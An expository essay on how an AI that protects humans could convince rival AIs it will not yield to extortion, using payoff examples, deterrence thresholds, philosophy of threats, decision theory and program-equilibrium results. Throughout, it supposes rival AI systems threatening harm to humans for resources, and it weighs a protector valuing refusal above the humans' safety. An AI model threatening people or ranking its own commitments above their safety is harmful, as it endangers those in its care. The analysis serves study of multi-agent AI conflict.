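# How an AI that protects humans could prove to rival AIs that it will not give in to threats

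## What must a rival believe before it stops threatening?

Extortion is a demand backed by a threat of harm. The target can give in, or refuse and risk the harm. Economists and political theorists have long studied how a target might instead convince would-be extortionists beforehand that threats will gain them nothing, so that they have no reason to threaten. Governments try to do this when they vow never to pay ransom for hostages. *To Bargain or Not To Bargain* (Lapan and Sandler, 1988) uses a simple game to work out when a government would want to bind itself in advance to such a rule.

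The same problem could arise between AI systems. Suppose one AI, the protector, has the job of keeping a group of humans safe and controls things of value, such as money, computing capacity and access to a power grid. A second AI, the rival, wants some of what the protector controls and can hurt the humans. It threatens to do so unless the protector hands over the computing capacity. The protector concedes if it gives the rival what it demands under that threat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists coercion and extortion among the ways AI systems could come into conflict, and notes that the threats might target humans directly or AI systems that act for them.

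A refusal policy is a rule, set before any threat arrives, not to concede. If a rival carries out its threat anyway, the humans it harms would have been better off had the protector conceded. All of the benefit comes from threats that rivals never make because they expect a refusal, so the policy's value depends on its effect on the rival's reasoning. Hammond and colleagues make a similar point about states, observing that one that refuses to negotiate with terrorists may sacrifice some lives but save more in the long run through its reputation. The economist Thomas Schelling built his account of deterrence on this point in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which treats deterrence as persuading an adversary that holding back is in its own interest, a task that takes different skills from fighting well.

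### A worked example

Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* gives a simple case of extortion. Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money but cost her $500 to press. She threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000.

The rival takes Alice's role and the protector takes Bob's. If the protector gives in to the demand, the rival gains 1,000 and the protector loses 1,000. If the rival carries out the threat, it loses 500 in effort, equipment and exposure, and the protector loses 10,000, which now represents injury to the humans in its care.

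| What happens | Rival | Protector |
|---|---|---|
| The rival makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| The rival threatens and the protector concedes | +1,000 | −1,000 |
| The rival threatens, the protector refuses, the rival does the harm | −500 | −10,000 |
| The rival threatens, the protector refuses, the rival backs down | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such quantities for AI systems. The 10,000 means only that the protector considers the injury ten times as bad as losing what the rival wants, and it is not a valuation of anyone's life. The last row assumes that making an empty threat has no downside. The discussion of bluffing below drops this simplification.

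### Extortion, trade and retaliation

A protector that refused every conditional demand would be useless, because ordinary trade consists of such demands. A seller who says "pay 1,000 or I keep the goods" is also attaching an unwelcome consequence to refusal. A threat differs from a trade offer in how refusal compares with the default, meaning what would have happened had nobody made a demand. A buyer who refuses ends up at the default, but a protector that refuses ends up at −10,000, far below the default, if the rival does the harm.

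Stuart Armstrong's *Extortion and trade negotiations* turns this into four conditions. The target's surrender must be the extortionist's best outcome, or there would be no point in making the threat. Surrender must leave the target worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must leave the extortionist worse off than if it had backed down or never made the threat. The carried-out threat must also leave the target worse off than the default, which is the condition that distinguishes extortion from hard bargaining. The running example meets all four.

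Retaliation also lowers both sides' payoffs, but it responds to something harmful or uncooperative that the other side did first. Baumann's companion essay, *Factors of extortion scenarios*, suggests that people condemn extortion but tolerate proportionate retaliation because most agents are worse off in a world where extortion works, while the prospect of retaliation can keep everyone cooperating. A protector that treated retaliation as extortion would ignore penalties for its own bad conduct, and other AI systems would have good reason to fear it.

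Schelling called something a threat only if the threatener would prefer not to carry it out when the time came. If it would act anyway out of self-interest, it is giving a warning. A householder who tells a trespasser he will call the police is giving a warning, but one who says he will shoot is making a threat. A policy of refusing to give in cannot deter the harm in a warning, because the party giving it would act even with no hope of a concession.

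All of this depends on the default, and the parties may disagree about what the default is. Armstrong's best example is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans assumed that Cuba would have no nuclear missiles, while the Soviets assumed that a country could station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Each could see the other as the aggressor. A rival AI could likewise claim that the computing capacity had always been its own, or that the harm is a regrettable side effect that it needs help to prevent. This seems to be a weakness of refusal policies in practice. Schelling advised anyone making a threat to leave as little room as possible for judgment about when it applies, because the other side will count on the loopholes. The same advice applies to a rule of refusal.

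### What game theory predicts

Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, describes a Nash equilibrium as a complete prediction of what every player will do, in which each player's strategy is the best response to the others' predicted strategies. Nobody who believes the prediction has a reason to depart from it. Suppose for now that the rival has a device that makes it carry out any threat the protector refuses. The example then has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the rival threatens and the protector concedes, because it would lose 1,000 by conceding and 10,000 by refusing. In the other, the protector would refuse, so the rival stays quiet because it would lose 500 by threatening. The payoffs alone do not settle which equilibrium occurs, because that depends on what each side expects the other to do.

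The second equilibrium looks fragile because it rests on a refusal that the protector never has to make. Game theorists have a stricter test for such cases, called subgame perfection. A subgame is the part of the game that remains after some moves, and an equilibrium is subgame perfect if the players' strategies are still best responses in every subgame, including those they never expect to reach. The test rules out predictions that depend on a player doing something it would not want to do when the moment came. Jesse Clifton's 2019 research agenda on conflict among advanced AI systems, published by the Effective Altruism Foundation, applies the test to a one-off threat. Without its device, the rival would lose 500 and gain nothing by doing the harm after a refusal, so it would back down. The protector can see this and refuses, so the threat fails.

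Rivals may not always be like this, and the agenda gives several reasons why. A threatener who meets the same parties repeatedly can build a record of following through. In the Ultimatum Game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other can accept or leave both with nothing. Humans turn down insulting offers even though they lose money by doing so, and AI systems that learn from humans or from competition with other AIs might pick up similar habits. The threatener can also make a commitment, a step taken now that makes backing down later impossible or damaging. If it does, the protector is better off conceding, because the threat is sure to be carried out, so refusing is now the move the protector would not want to make. Both the threat and the refusal therefore need something beyond the payoffs to make them believable.

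### Having a policy, showing it and being believed

A protector can have three properties that are easily confused. It has a refusal policy if it would refuse to give in to threats. The policy is legible if a rival can find out what it is, and credible if the rival has good reason to believe that the protector will follow it when a threat comes. Hammond and colleagues define commitment and credibility similarly. An actor is committed when abandoning a course of action would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off, and the commitment is credible when others believe the actor will go through with it.

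Each of these properties can exist without the others. If a protector would never concede but no outsider can examine it, its policy is not legible. Rivals will threaten it as they would threaten anyone, it will refuse, and the humans will bear the harm without any benefit from deterrence. Declared policies on hostages show the opposite failure. The rule is public, but governments break it, which gives readers grounds to doubt it. Sandler and Arce's *Terrorism and game theory* (2003) recalls that the Reagan administration traded arms for the release of three American captives in 1985 and 1986, and that Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists had seized at Maalot in 1974.

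Showing a rival the policy in greater detail does not always tell it what the AI will do. The agenda from the Effective Altruism Foundation describes two robots that can read each other's programs and then each press a button. Even a robot that reads the other's program perfectly cannot be sure what the other will do unless somebody has verified that the program's output controls which button the other presses.

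Finally, a protector that would concede to a threat is as safe as one that would refuse, as long as the rival believes it would refuse. Schelling noted that a person who passes himself off as too obstinate to heed a threat may deter it, provided he does so before the threatener is committed.

### The deterrence threshold

How sure does the rival have to be? Take a rival that always carries out its threats when the protector refuses. Write g for what it gains from a concession, c for what carrying out the threat costs it, and p for the chance that the protector concedes. Threatening wins g with probability p and loses c with probability 1 − p. Staying quiet yields nothing either way. A rival that goes by its average payoff will therefore threaten when

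pg > (1 − p)c,

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + g).

The deterrence threshold is c/(g + c), where g is what the rival gains if the protector concedes and c is what the rival loses if it refuses. With g at 1,000 and c at 500, the threshold is 500/1,500, or one third. Against a protector that concedes half the time, a threat is worth 500 − 250 = 250 to the rival on average. Against one that concedes one time in five, it is worth 200 − 400 = −200, so the rival does better not to threaten. In a chapter on threats that may fail, Schelling gives the same condition in terms of the chance of failure. With these payoffs, a threat is worth making only if it fails less than two thirds of the time.

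So perfect refusal is more than this rival requires. A protector known to give in to a quarter of threats would still deter it.

The protector's loss of 10,000 does not appear in the formula. Baumann's first essay, *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, gives three rules of thumb for when extortion works well. One is that the threat should hurt the target more than it hurts the threatener (here by a factor of 20). Schelling denied that this is necessary. Someone with a new car can threaten to smash an old one, and the threat may work if the other driver believes it. The two positions can be reconciled, because the size of the harm affects how likely the protector is to concede, and so enters the rival's sum indirectly, through p.

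The threshold depends directly on the ratio of the rival's gain to its loss, another of Baumann's measures. It equals 1 divided by one plus the ratio, so the example's ratio of 2 gives a threshold of one third. If pressing the button cost the rival 5,000 instead of 500, a variant Baumann considers, the threshold would rise to five sixths, and even a protector fairly likely to give in would be safe. A counterthreat also raises the threshold. Baumann gives Bob a button of his own that destroys 2,000 of Alice's money at a cost to Bob of 1,000. If the protector had such a button and were certain to use it whenever the rival did the harm, the rival's cost of following through would be 2,500 and the threshold about 71 per cent. If this failed to deter the rival, the protector's loss would grow to 11,000, and the humans' side would bear the extra loss.

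The cost c can also be small or even negative. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that carrying out a threat can win the threatener respect, as it may for a member of the mafia, and makes later threats more believable. If those benefits outweigh the 500, the threatener gains by threatening and doing the harm even when p is zero, and nothing the protector shows about its own firmness will deter it.

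A calculating rival can also lower c deliberately by threatening a chance of harm instead of certain harm, a tactic that Schelling showed can be worthwhile. In the example, the protector loses 1,000 by conceding and 10,000 if the harm occurs, so conceding has the lower expected loss whenever the risk of harm is above one in ten. If the rival could bind itself to a lottery with odds just over one in ten, its expected loss after a refusal would be about 50, and its threshold would fall from 33 per cent to about 5 per cent. Schelling himself cautioned that the model assumes a threat is equally likely to fail whatever its size. A protector might well be readier to stand firm against a ten per cent risk than against certain harm.

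### Rivals that bluff

The rival may have no intention of doing anything. Suppose that it never carries out its threats, and that making one costs it a small amount k, whether or not the protector pays. The cost might be the effort of sounding convincing, or some lost goodwill with others who might have traded with it. The threat now pays when pg > k, that is, when

p > k / g.

When k is 10, the rival threatens any protector it expects to give in to more than one threat in a hundred. The protector that gave in to a quarter of threats was safe from the rival that always followed through, but this rival would threaten it repeatedly.

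A protector could safely refuse any threat it knew was a bluff, but often it will not be able to tell. Suppose a threat would do 10,000 units of harm if carried out, and giving in would do 1,000. A protector that weighs each threat on its merits will give in whenever it thinks the chance that the threat is real is above one in ten. Bluffing can therefore work even when fairly few rivals are serious.

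Most rivals would presumably fall between the two types. If a rival loses k by making a threat and carries it out after a fraction q of refusals, the two conditions combine into p > (k + qc) / (g + qc). The demand is 1,000 throughout the table.

| Rival | Chance of a concession above which it threatens |
|---|---|
| Always follows through, at a cost of 5,000 | 83% |
| Always follows through, and faces the counterthreat | 71% |
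| Always follows through, at a cost of 500 | 33% |
| Pays 10 to threaten, follows through one time in ten | 6% |
| Pays 10 to threaten, never follows through | 1% |

A protector will rarely know which row describes its rival. To deter every rival in the table, it must meet the standard in the last row, where usually refusing threats has almost no deterrent effect.

### Whose estimate counts

In these formulas, p is the rival's own estimate of the probability that the protector will concede, and it may be badly wrong. Take the rival that always follows through and loses 500 by doing so. If its estimate is 20 per cent when the true probability is 60, it makes no threat, although it would have gained by making one. If its estimate is 50 per cent and the protector in fact never concedes, it threatens, meets a refusal and does the harm. Humans then suffer even though the protector followed its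 policy exactly, because the rival did not know that the protector would refuse.

Evidence of refusal is therefore useful only when it moves the rival's estimate of p, the chance that the AI gives in, below the threshold. Lowering this rival's estimate from 90 per cent to 40 achieves nothing. Lowering it from 40 to 30 ends the threats, and going from 30 to zero adds no further safety, at least until a rival appears that would make threats at a lower p.

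The strength of the evidence matters too, because anyone who might be threatened would like to pass for a refuser. *Factors of extortion scenarios* concludes that a rational threatener should update on a signal only to the extent that the signal is hard to fake. Suppose the rival thinks the protector is equally likely to be a true refuser, which never concedes, or a pretender, which always does. Its estimate of p is one half, so it threatens. It then sees evidence that a true refuser is L times as likely to produce as a pretender. By Bayes' rule, the odds become L to 1 in favour of a true refuser, and the estimate of p drops to 1/(1 + L). To bring p below one third, L has to be more than 2. A public vow never to concede has an L of about 1, since pretenders would make the vow just as readily. To deter the rival that bluffs for 10, L has to be more than 99. A test that every true refuser and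 only one pretender in fifty passed would not be enough, because its L is 50.

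## Why is a protector's refusal hard to believe?

The protector has good reason to adopt a refusal policy before any threat arrives, but most of that reason is gone once one does. Suppose the rival in the running example has made its demand and has a device that will make it carry out the threat if refused. The protector now loses 1,000 if it concedes and 10,000 if it refuses. The policy was supposed to prevent this threat, and refusing cannot undo its failure. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when the planner will want to drop it once the time comes to carry it out.

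A rival can predict that a protector deciding case by case will give in once the chance that the threat is real passes one in ten. If the protector cared ten times as much about the humans, so that their injury counted as 100,000, it would give in once the chance passed one in a hundred. A protector that hardly cared, and put the injury at 1,500, would refuse unless the chance was above two thirds. So the more a protector cares about harm to the humans, the less a rival should expect it to refuse.

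Nuclear deterrence has the same difficulty. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, describes the head of a superpower who cares only about keeping total harm low. The enemy can read the leader's character, so only a sincere intention to retaliate would make an attack less likely. But after an attack, retaliating would just add more harm. If nobody can rationally intend a pointless act, then people who want to prevent massive harm cannot deter it, because of their own aversion to harm. The leader would do the extra harm himself, while the protector would fail to stop a rival from doing it. In both cases, the agent has to pick the worse of the two outcomes still available, for the sake of a deterrent that has already failed.

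Frank Zagare thinks classical deterrence theory never dealt with this problem. In *Double Deterrence*, Zagare (2023) says the theory assumes that players are rational when others deter them but irrational when they deter others. He quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1959 that "the enemy must expect us to be vindictive and irrational if he attacks us". A refusal policy likewise requires the rival to weigh its own costs carefully and to believe that the protector will not do the same.

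If other rivals are watching, refusing one threat may prevent later ones, which gives the protector a reason to hold out at the time. Philosophers who discuss the problem often set this aside and consider a refusal that brings no further benefit.

### Your Fatal Threat

The best-known version of this problem comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit imagines people who are transparent, meaning that they cannot deceive one another, and never self-denying, meaning that they never do what they believe will be worse for themselves. In this society, a person benefits from becoming a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. Others can see that he means them, and they give in because resisting would be worse for them. He can demand the largest share of whatever people produce together, or enslave them.

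Parfit's answer is to become a threat-ignorer, someone who never gives in to threats, however much he loses by refusing. A threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, will not threaten someone he can see is a threat-ignorer, because the threat would fail and he would then harm himself by carrying it out. This is the equilibrium in which the protector would refuse and the rival makes no threat. Parfit's people reach it by changing what kind of agents they are, and others can see the change because these people are transparent.

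He then tests the idea with a story that he later named Your Fatal Threat. Two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow the island up. He forces the other man to work for him by threatening to explode it. The only limit on his power is that he must leave the other man's life worth living, since otherwise giving in would be no better than dying. Killing the threat-fulfiller would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

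The slave finds a way to make himself a transparent threat-ignorer. The bomber might still threaten him, but the risk is small because a new threat would clearly be worse for the bomber, and the slave will probably gain his freedom. Parfit thinks the change is rational, and it works. Then, by bad luck, the bomber briefly forgets that the former slave has changed, sees him pick a coconut, and repeats his old threat to get it. The threat-ignorer knows that the bomber will carry it out, but he keeps the coconut, and the bomb kills them both.

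Parfit argues that it was rational for the man to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational for him to act on it, because refusing was disastrous for him and better for nobody. Parfit grants that the man had to change his beliefs to become a threat-ignorer and now sincerely thinks that ignoring threats is rational, but this does not make the belief true. People might likewise have good reason to make themselves believe that the Earth is flat, if believing it benefited them enough.

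On Parfit's view, a protector that could transparently adopt a refusal policy might well be right to do so. But his view also gives a rival some reason to hope that a threat would work. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), he adds a rescue party that has just landed on the beach, so the man will soon be free if he gives up the coconut. Parfit concludes that the man should now try to lose his disposition, and that he acts rationally if he manages to overcome it and hands over the coconut. A protector that reasons this way will try to abandon its refusal policy once it is threatened, and will refuse only if its disposition to refuse is too strong for it to overcome.

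### Gauthier's defence of following through

The philosopher David Gauthier took the opposite view. He held that if it is best for an agent to have a disposition, then acting on it is rational, even when the act itself makes things worse. He applied this to nuclear retaliation in a 1984 paper. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs his argument as follows. Intending to retaliate makes an attack less likely, so the intention is rational. Nobody can rationally intend an irrational act, so retaliating must be rational too.

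As MacIntosh remarks, this sounds like a bad argument, since it moves from "it would be useful if this were true" to "it is true". But Gauthier argued more fully that an agent can choose a disposition first and then act on it, and that agents who do this will fare better than agents who decide afresh at every step. He thought that if the purpose of being rational is to do well, we should judge whether the disposition is rational, and count an act as rational if it comes from a rational disposition.

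David Lewis held that it could be right to form the deterrent intention but that it would not be right to fulfil it. *Devil's Bargains* (1984) presents this combination as a paradox. Parfit sided with Lewis and explained that the act does not inherit the rightness of the intention because a policy needs only the disposition to work, and the acts that result are unwelcome side effects. In the running example, the humans are safe because the rival believes the protector would refuse. A refusal after the threat adds nothing to that safety unless some other rival learns from it.

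Parfit describes how Gauthier gradually weakened his claim about when it is rational to act on a disposition. At first, Gauthier held that it is rational if, on acquiring the disposition, one reasonably believed it would make one's life go better. By that standard the threat-ignorer should keep the coconut and die, and Gauthier accepted this. Later he required that one still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made one's life go better. This seems to allow the man to give up the coconut, since his disposition is about to kill him. Parfit replied by supposing that the disposition had already saved the man's life once. It has then done him more good than harm overall, so by the revised standard he should again keep the coconut and die.

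Gauthier could instead say that the disposition must benefit the agent at the time of acting. That handles the coconut case, but it would let people break their promises as soon as keeping them stopped being useful, and Gauthier mainly wanted to show that keeping promises is rational. It would also defeat a refusal policy, because a protector that may drop its policy whenever the policy stops being useful will drop it when a serious threat arrives, and rivals can predict that.

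### When is a failed policy still worth following?

In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier withdrew his general defence of deterrence and offered a narrower test. When the time comes to honour a commitment, the agent should compare how things will go if it does with how they would have gone if it had never made the commitment.

He illustrates the test with two farming stories. In the first, a farmer promises to help with his neighbour's harvest if the neighbour first helps with his. Once he has the help, returning it is only extra work for him, but he still ends up better off than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone, so keeping the promise is rational. In the second, the neighbour plans to stop helping to maintain a shared lane, and the farmer threatens to let the lane go to ruin if he does. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the farmer without a usable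 lane, which is worse for him than if he had made no threat and maintained the lane alone. Carrying out the threat is therefore irrational, and a rational farmer who knows this cannot sincerely make it.

Gauthier then allows that an act can pass his test as part of a wider policy even if the act itself leaves the agent worse off. A firm that always retaliates against price-cutting may lose money on one occasion and still be better off than it would have been without the policy. He says little about the target of a threat, beyond suggesting that a policy of resisting threats may be the rational response to a would-be threatener, but his test applies readily to the protector.

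Suppose that without a refusal policy the protector would concede to every threat and lose 1,000 each time. With the policy, a rival still makes one threat, and the protector loses 10,000 by refusing it. If the policy prevents at least ten other threats, the protector is still better off, because it would have lost 11,000 by conceding to all eleven. A rival that knows the protector reasons this way should then believe it will refuse. But if refusing that one threat would lead to 1,000,000 of harm, the policy must prevent a thousand others to make up for the loss. Gauthier applied the same limit to the agent making the threat. He thought that no rational agent could sincerely make an "apocalyptic" threat, one that would lose the agent more if carried out than the whole policy of threatening could ever gain.

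If a protector's refusal is believable only when what it saves by refusing outweighs the threatened harm, a rival has reason to threaten something so terrible that no savings could outweigh it. The remaining obstacle for the rival is that larger harms may be harder to carry out and harder to make believable.

MacIntosh has a more general objection, which he calls the reversion problem. The best disposition before an attack is to retaliate, but the best disposition after one is not to. If an agent should act on whichever disposition is best, it should switch once it is attacked, and since everyone can foresee the switch, the original disposition deters nobody. Gauthier answers that a rational agent does not recalculate its dispositions at every moment. MacIntosh replies that after the attack it would be best to become an agent that does.

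In the later paper, MacIntosh argues that Gauthier's 1994 theory does not avoid this problem and also has contradictory implications. If a leader could arrange to be brainwashed into wanting to retaliate, this would make an attack less likely and leave him better off. The theory therefore implies that he should do it, but also that he should not, because he would end up with an intention that is irrational by the theory's own standards.

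MacIntosh's remedy is for the agent to change what it wants. Someone who has come to want retaliation for its own sake acts rationally in retaliating, so others can expect him to do it. In the running example, the protector would have to care more about not giving in than about the difference of 9,000 between refusing and conceding. A rival that saw this desire would have reason to believe that the protector would refuse. The humans might reasonably be uneasy, because when they are hostages their protector would want something else more than their safety.

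### What the main decision theories recommend

Decision theorists, who study which option an agent should choose given its beliefs and values, disagree about threats along similar lines. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares the outcomes each act would cause and treats everything the act cannot affect as fixed. The rival has already made its threat, so that is fixed. If the protector believes the threat, it compares a loss of 1,000 from conceding with a loss of 10,000 from refusing, and concedes.

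A causal protector would still choose to bind itself before a threat is made, because rivals who could see that it was bound would leave it alone. But if nothing binds it when the threat comes, it has no reason to refuse, since having wanted earlier to refuse does not change the options it has now.

An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, by asking which policy would have looked best before it learned which situation it was in. It then follows that policy even when it knows that another act would now turn out better. An agent that follows functional decision theory behaves similarly, but for a different reason. It treats its choice as the output of a procedure, and asks what would happen if that procedure gave one output or another wherever something runs or predicts it. A rival that forecasts the protector's choice by modelling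 its reasoning is in effect running the same procedure. If the procedure's output is "refuse", the rival forecasts a refusal and makes no threat.

Suppose a very good predictor knows an embarrassing secret about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay 100 dollars. Making the threat has a small downside for him, so he would not have made it if he had predicted that you would refuse. He threatens a causal decision theorist who cannot bind herself to refuse, because she would pay, but he hardly ever threatens an agent that follows updateless or functional decision theory, because it would not.

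An obvious objection is that this works only if the rival really does predict the choice. It is possible to work out how good the prediction must be in the running example. Say that the rival predicts the protector's policy correctly with probability a, and threatens only when it expects a concession. A protector that always refuses meets a threat only when the rival makes a mistake, and loses 10,000 × (1 − a) on average. A protector that always concedes meets one whenever the rival gets it right, and loses 1,000 × a. Refusing is the better policy when

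10,000 × (1 − a) < 1,000 × a,

which means that a must be above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

| How often the rival predicts correctly | Average loss from always refusing | Average loss from always conceding |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 500 |
| 80% | 2,000 | 800 |
| 91% | 900 | 910 |
| 99% | 100 | 990 |

An updateless protector that thought its rivals predicted correctly 80 per cent of the time would therefore concede, in line with its own decision theory. Here too, the more the protector cares about the humans, the more accurate a rival's predictions must be for refusing to be the better policy. With the injury at 100,000, they must be right about 99 per cent of the time.

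For refusal to deter a rival, the rival's prediction must also depend on how this particular protector chooses. A rival might instead assume that AI systems of a certain kind usually give in. That assumption could often be right, but the protector's decision won't change it, so refusing gains the protector nothing with that rival. Rivals that threaten everyone without predicting how each will respond, or that committed to their threats before making a prediction, are harder still to deal with.

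Critics of the functional theory also say that it recommends absurd acts. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a case in which an agent must take one of two boxes, filled by a nearly infallible predictor. The agent can see a bomb in the left box. The right box is safe, but taking it costs a small fee. The predictor put the bomb in the left box because it expected the agent to take the right one. If it had expected the agent to take the left box, it would have put nothing there. A functional decision theorist takes the left box even though it means dying, because agents who choose this way almost never find a bomb and almost always save the fee. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz has called such advice insane. The case closely resembles the coconut case, since the agent follows a policy that was excellent beforehand to a death it can plainly see coming.

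Defenders can stop claiming that taking the bomb is rational and claim only that one should have committed oneself to taking it. They would then disagree little with Parfit. Both would tell the agent to become a refuser if it can, but they differ over whether to call the eventual refusal rational.

### What a rival has to judge

The rival is trying to predict what the protector will do, and that depends on where the refusal comes from, not on which name is right.

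If the refusal comes from the protector's reasoning, a rival can't be sure of it just by knowing which theory the protector accepts. The protector in the table refuses a rival that it thinks predicts correctly 99 per cent of the time, but concedes to one that it thinks predicts correctly 80 per cent of the time. A rival that can pass for a poor predictor may therefore win a concession without changing the protector's principles. The protector's other premises are open to the same attack. A rival might argue that its demand is really a trade offer, or that the policy was never meant to cover this case. The refusal is only as firm as the protector's resistance to such arguments, and a rival that is good at arguing may rate its chances above the deterrence threshold.

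If the refusal comes from a fixed disposition, arguments matter less, and the rival needs evidence about the disposition itself. In an example Parfit based on one of Schelling's, a robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a while, and the robber sees that threats are now pointless. Gauthier objected that the man's crazy behaviour is what convinces the robber, which would make the behaviour useful and therefore rational. Parfit answered by supposing that the robber sees the man take the drug and already knows what it does. Because the robber knows what caused the disposition, he has his evidence before the man does anything crazy.

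The drug also makes the man beat his children because he loves them and burn his manuscripts because he wants to keep them. A disposition crude enough to be convincing may likewise do damage in situations that don't involve threats. An AI that can alter itself also faces the problem of Parfit's rescue party, since a rival may expect it to remove the disposition as soon as a threat makes it harmful to keep.

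The protector may also refuse because something outside it prevents it from handing over what the rival wants. The rival can then examine that obstacle and ignore the protector's theory of rationality. The game theorists Brams and Kilgour thought Gauthier's reasoning about deterrence made sense only in this situation, where prior commitments guarantee that the threat will be carried out.

Gauthier saw less need for such devices. He discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, in which a donor who can read intentions will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you sincerely intend to drink a toxin the next morning that will make you ill for a day. You get the money whether or not you then drink it. Gauthier points out that you would happily spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin, if that were the only way to convince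 the donor. Deciding to drink it gets you the same million without the night on the couch, so he concludes that deciding must be rational too. But a rival that cannot read intentions has only devices like the straps and timer as evidence.

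## What can a rival learn by reading or running the protector's code?

An AI's behaviour comes from code, which another AI may be able to read, copy and run. Suppose a protector publishes the code it really runs. A rival can then read or run that code to work out how likely the protector is to concede. Whether the protector could secretly run something else, or hide an exception, is a separate problem.

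### Games between programs

Game theorists study this situation with program games, in which each player submits a computer program. Each program receives the other's source code as input and outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player would gain by changing their own program while the other's stayed the same. Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though others had described such programs in the 1980s.

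The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so in the ordinary game both defect. But if each player instead submits the program "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect", both programs cooperate. A player who switches to any other program gets at most 1, because the other player's program then defects.

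Tennenholtz also proved that, roughly, a program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players' moves could produce, as long as each player does at least as well as the worst result the others could force on it. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this theorem as its benchmark. In the running example, the rival can do the harm whatever the protector does, so the worst it can force on the protector is a loss of 10,000. The protector can force nothing worse than 0 on the rival. An outcome without threats meets this condition, but so does one in which the protector hands over 1,000, and so does one in which the protector always pays and the rival still does the harm half the time. That last outcome costs the protector 6,000 on average and earns the rival 750. Readable code makes more outcomes possible, and some of the new ones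 are much worse for the protector.

### Comparing, proving and running

The program that cooperates only with its own copies compares text, which is simple but fragile. As Critch points out, adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other. Writing one in C++ and the other in Python has the same effect. A player could instead keep a list of acceptable programs, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) that someone must then do all the reasoning beforehand, outside the program. A rival that spared only the refusers on its list would threaten a protector whose programmers had just corrected a spelling mistake in its code.

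A more robust method is to search for a proof about what the other program will do. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. Nobody can exploit FairBot as long as its proof system proves only true statements.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other. This is hard to predict, because each cooperates only after proving that the other will, so it looks as if both would fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two would do, and all of them got it wrong at first, as he had.

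The reason is a result in logic called Löb's theorem. It says that if a proof system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If it had a proof, each FairBot would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so the statement would be true. The proof system can prove this from the FairBots' code. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove that both cooperate, and the FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

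The original argument applies to idealised agents that can search proofs of any length. Critch proved a version for programs that search only proofs up to a fixed number of characters, and showed that they still cooperate if the limit is high enough. The two programs can differ, as long as each cooperates when it finds its proof and searches somewhat further when its opponent's code is longer. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) rewrote the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. They also settled an open question about what two particular proof-seeking programs do when they meet.

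A program that ignores its input and refuses every threat is much easier to prove things about than FairBot. Its behavior doesn't depend on the rival's, so the proof is short and doesn't need Löb's theorem. But it is just as easy to prove that a program always concedes. Barasz and colleagues describe another program, PrudentBot, that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and would defect against a program that always defects. An unconditional cooperator fails the second test, so PrudentBot defects against it, though it cooperates with FairBot and with itself. A rival could use a similar test to single out programs that always concede.

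The rival's designer must also decide what the rival does when its search finds no proof either way. A rival that threatens only when it can prove that the protector would concede will leave an unreadable protector alone, while one that threatens unless it can prove that the protector would refuse will threaten it.

The remaining method is simulation. The rival could run a copy of the protector, present it with the threat and watch the response, without understanding how the protector works. But two programs that each run the other before deciding will never finish. Caspar Oesterheld's solution is a program that cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent and copies what it does. His later paper, *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), describes it alongside the proof-based programs. If the probability of cooperating outright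 is one in twenty, a chain of such programs running each other ends after twenty runs on average. The probability must not be too high, or an opponent does better by defecting. With Oesterheld's payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 4 for a lone defector, this happens when the probability exceeds two thirds.

Oesterheld proves that this simulating program and the main proof-based programs also cooperate with each other, as long as the simulating program does not cooperate outright too often to pass PrudentBot's test. Protectors and rivals from different developers would therefore not need to agree on whether to inspect each other by simulation or by proof. The program that compares text cooperates with none of these programs.

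Simulation becomes harder with three or more players. A program that runs two opponents, each of which runs two more, may never stop. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving the programs the same random numbers, which determine how deep the simulations go. They also prove that without shared random numbers, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows. One difficulty is working out who started a conflict. If a program simulates one player at random and sees it defect, that player might be an aggressor or might be punishing the third player for defecting earlier. A protector that ran copies of two rivals could likewise have trouble telling a rival that is extorting from one that is retaliating.

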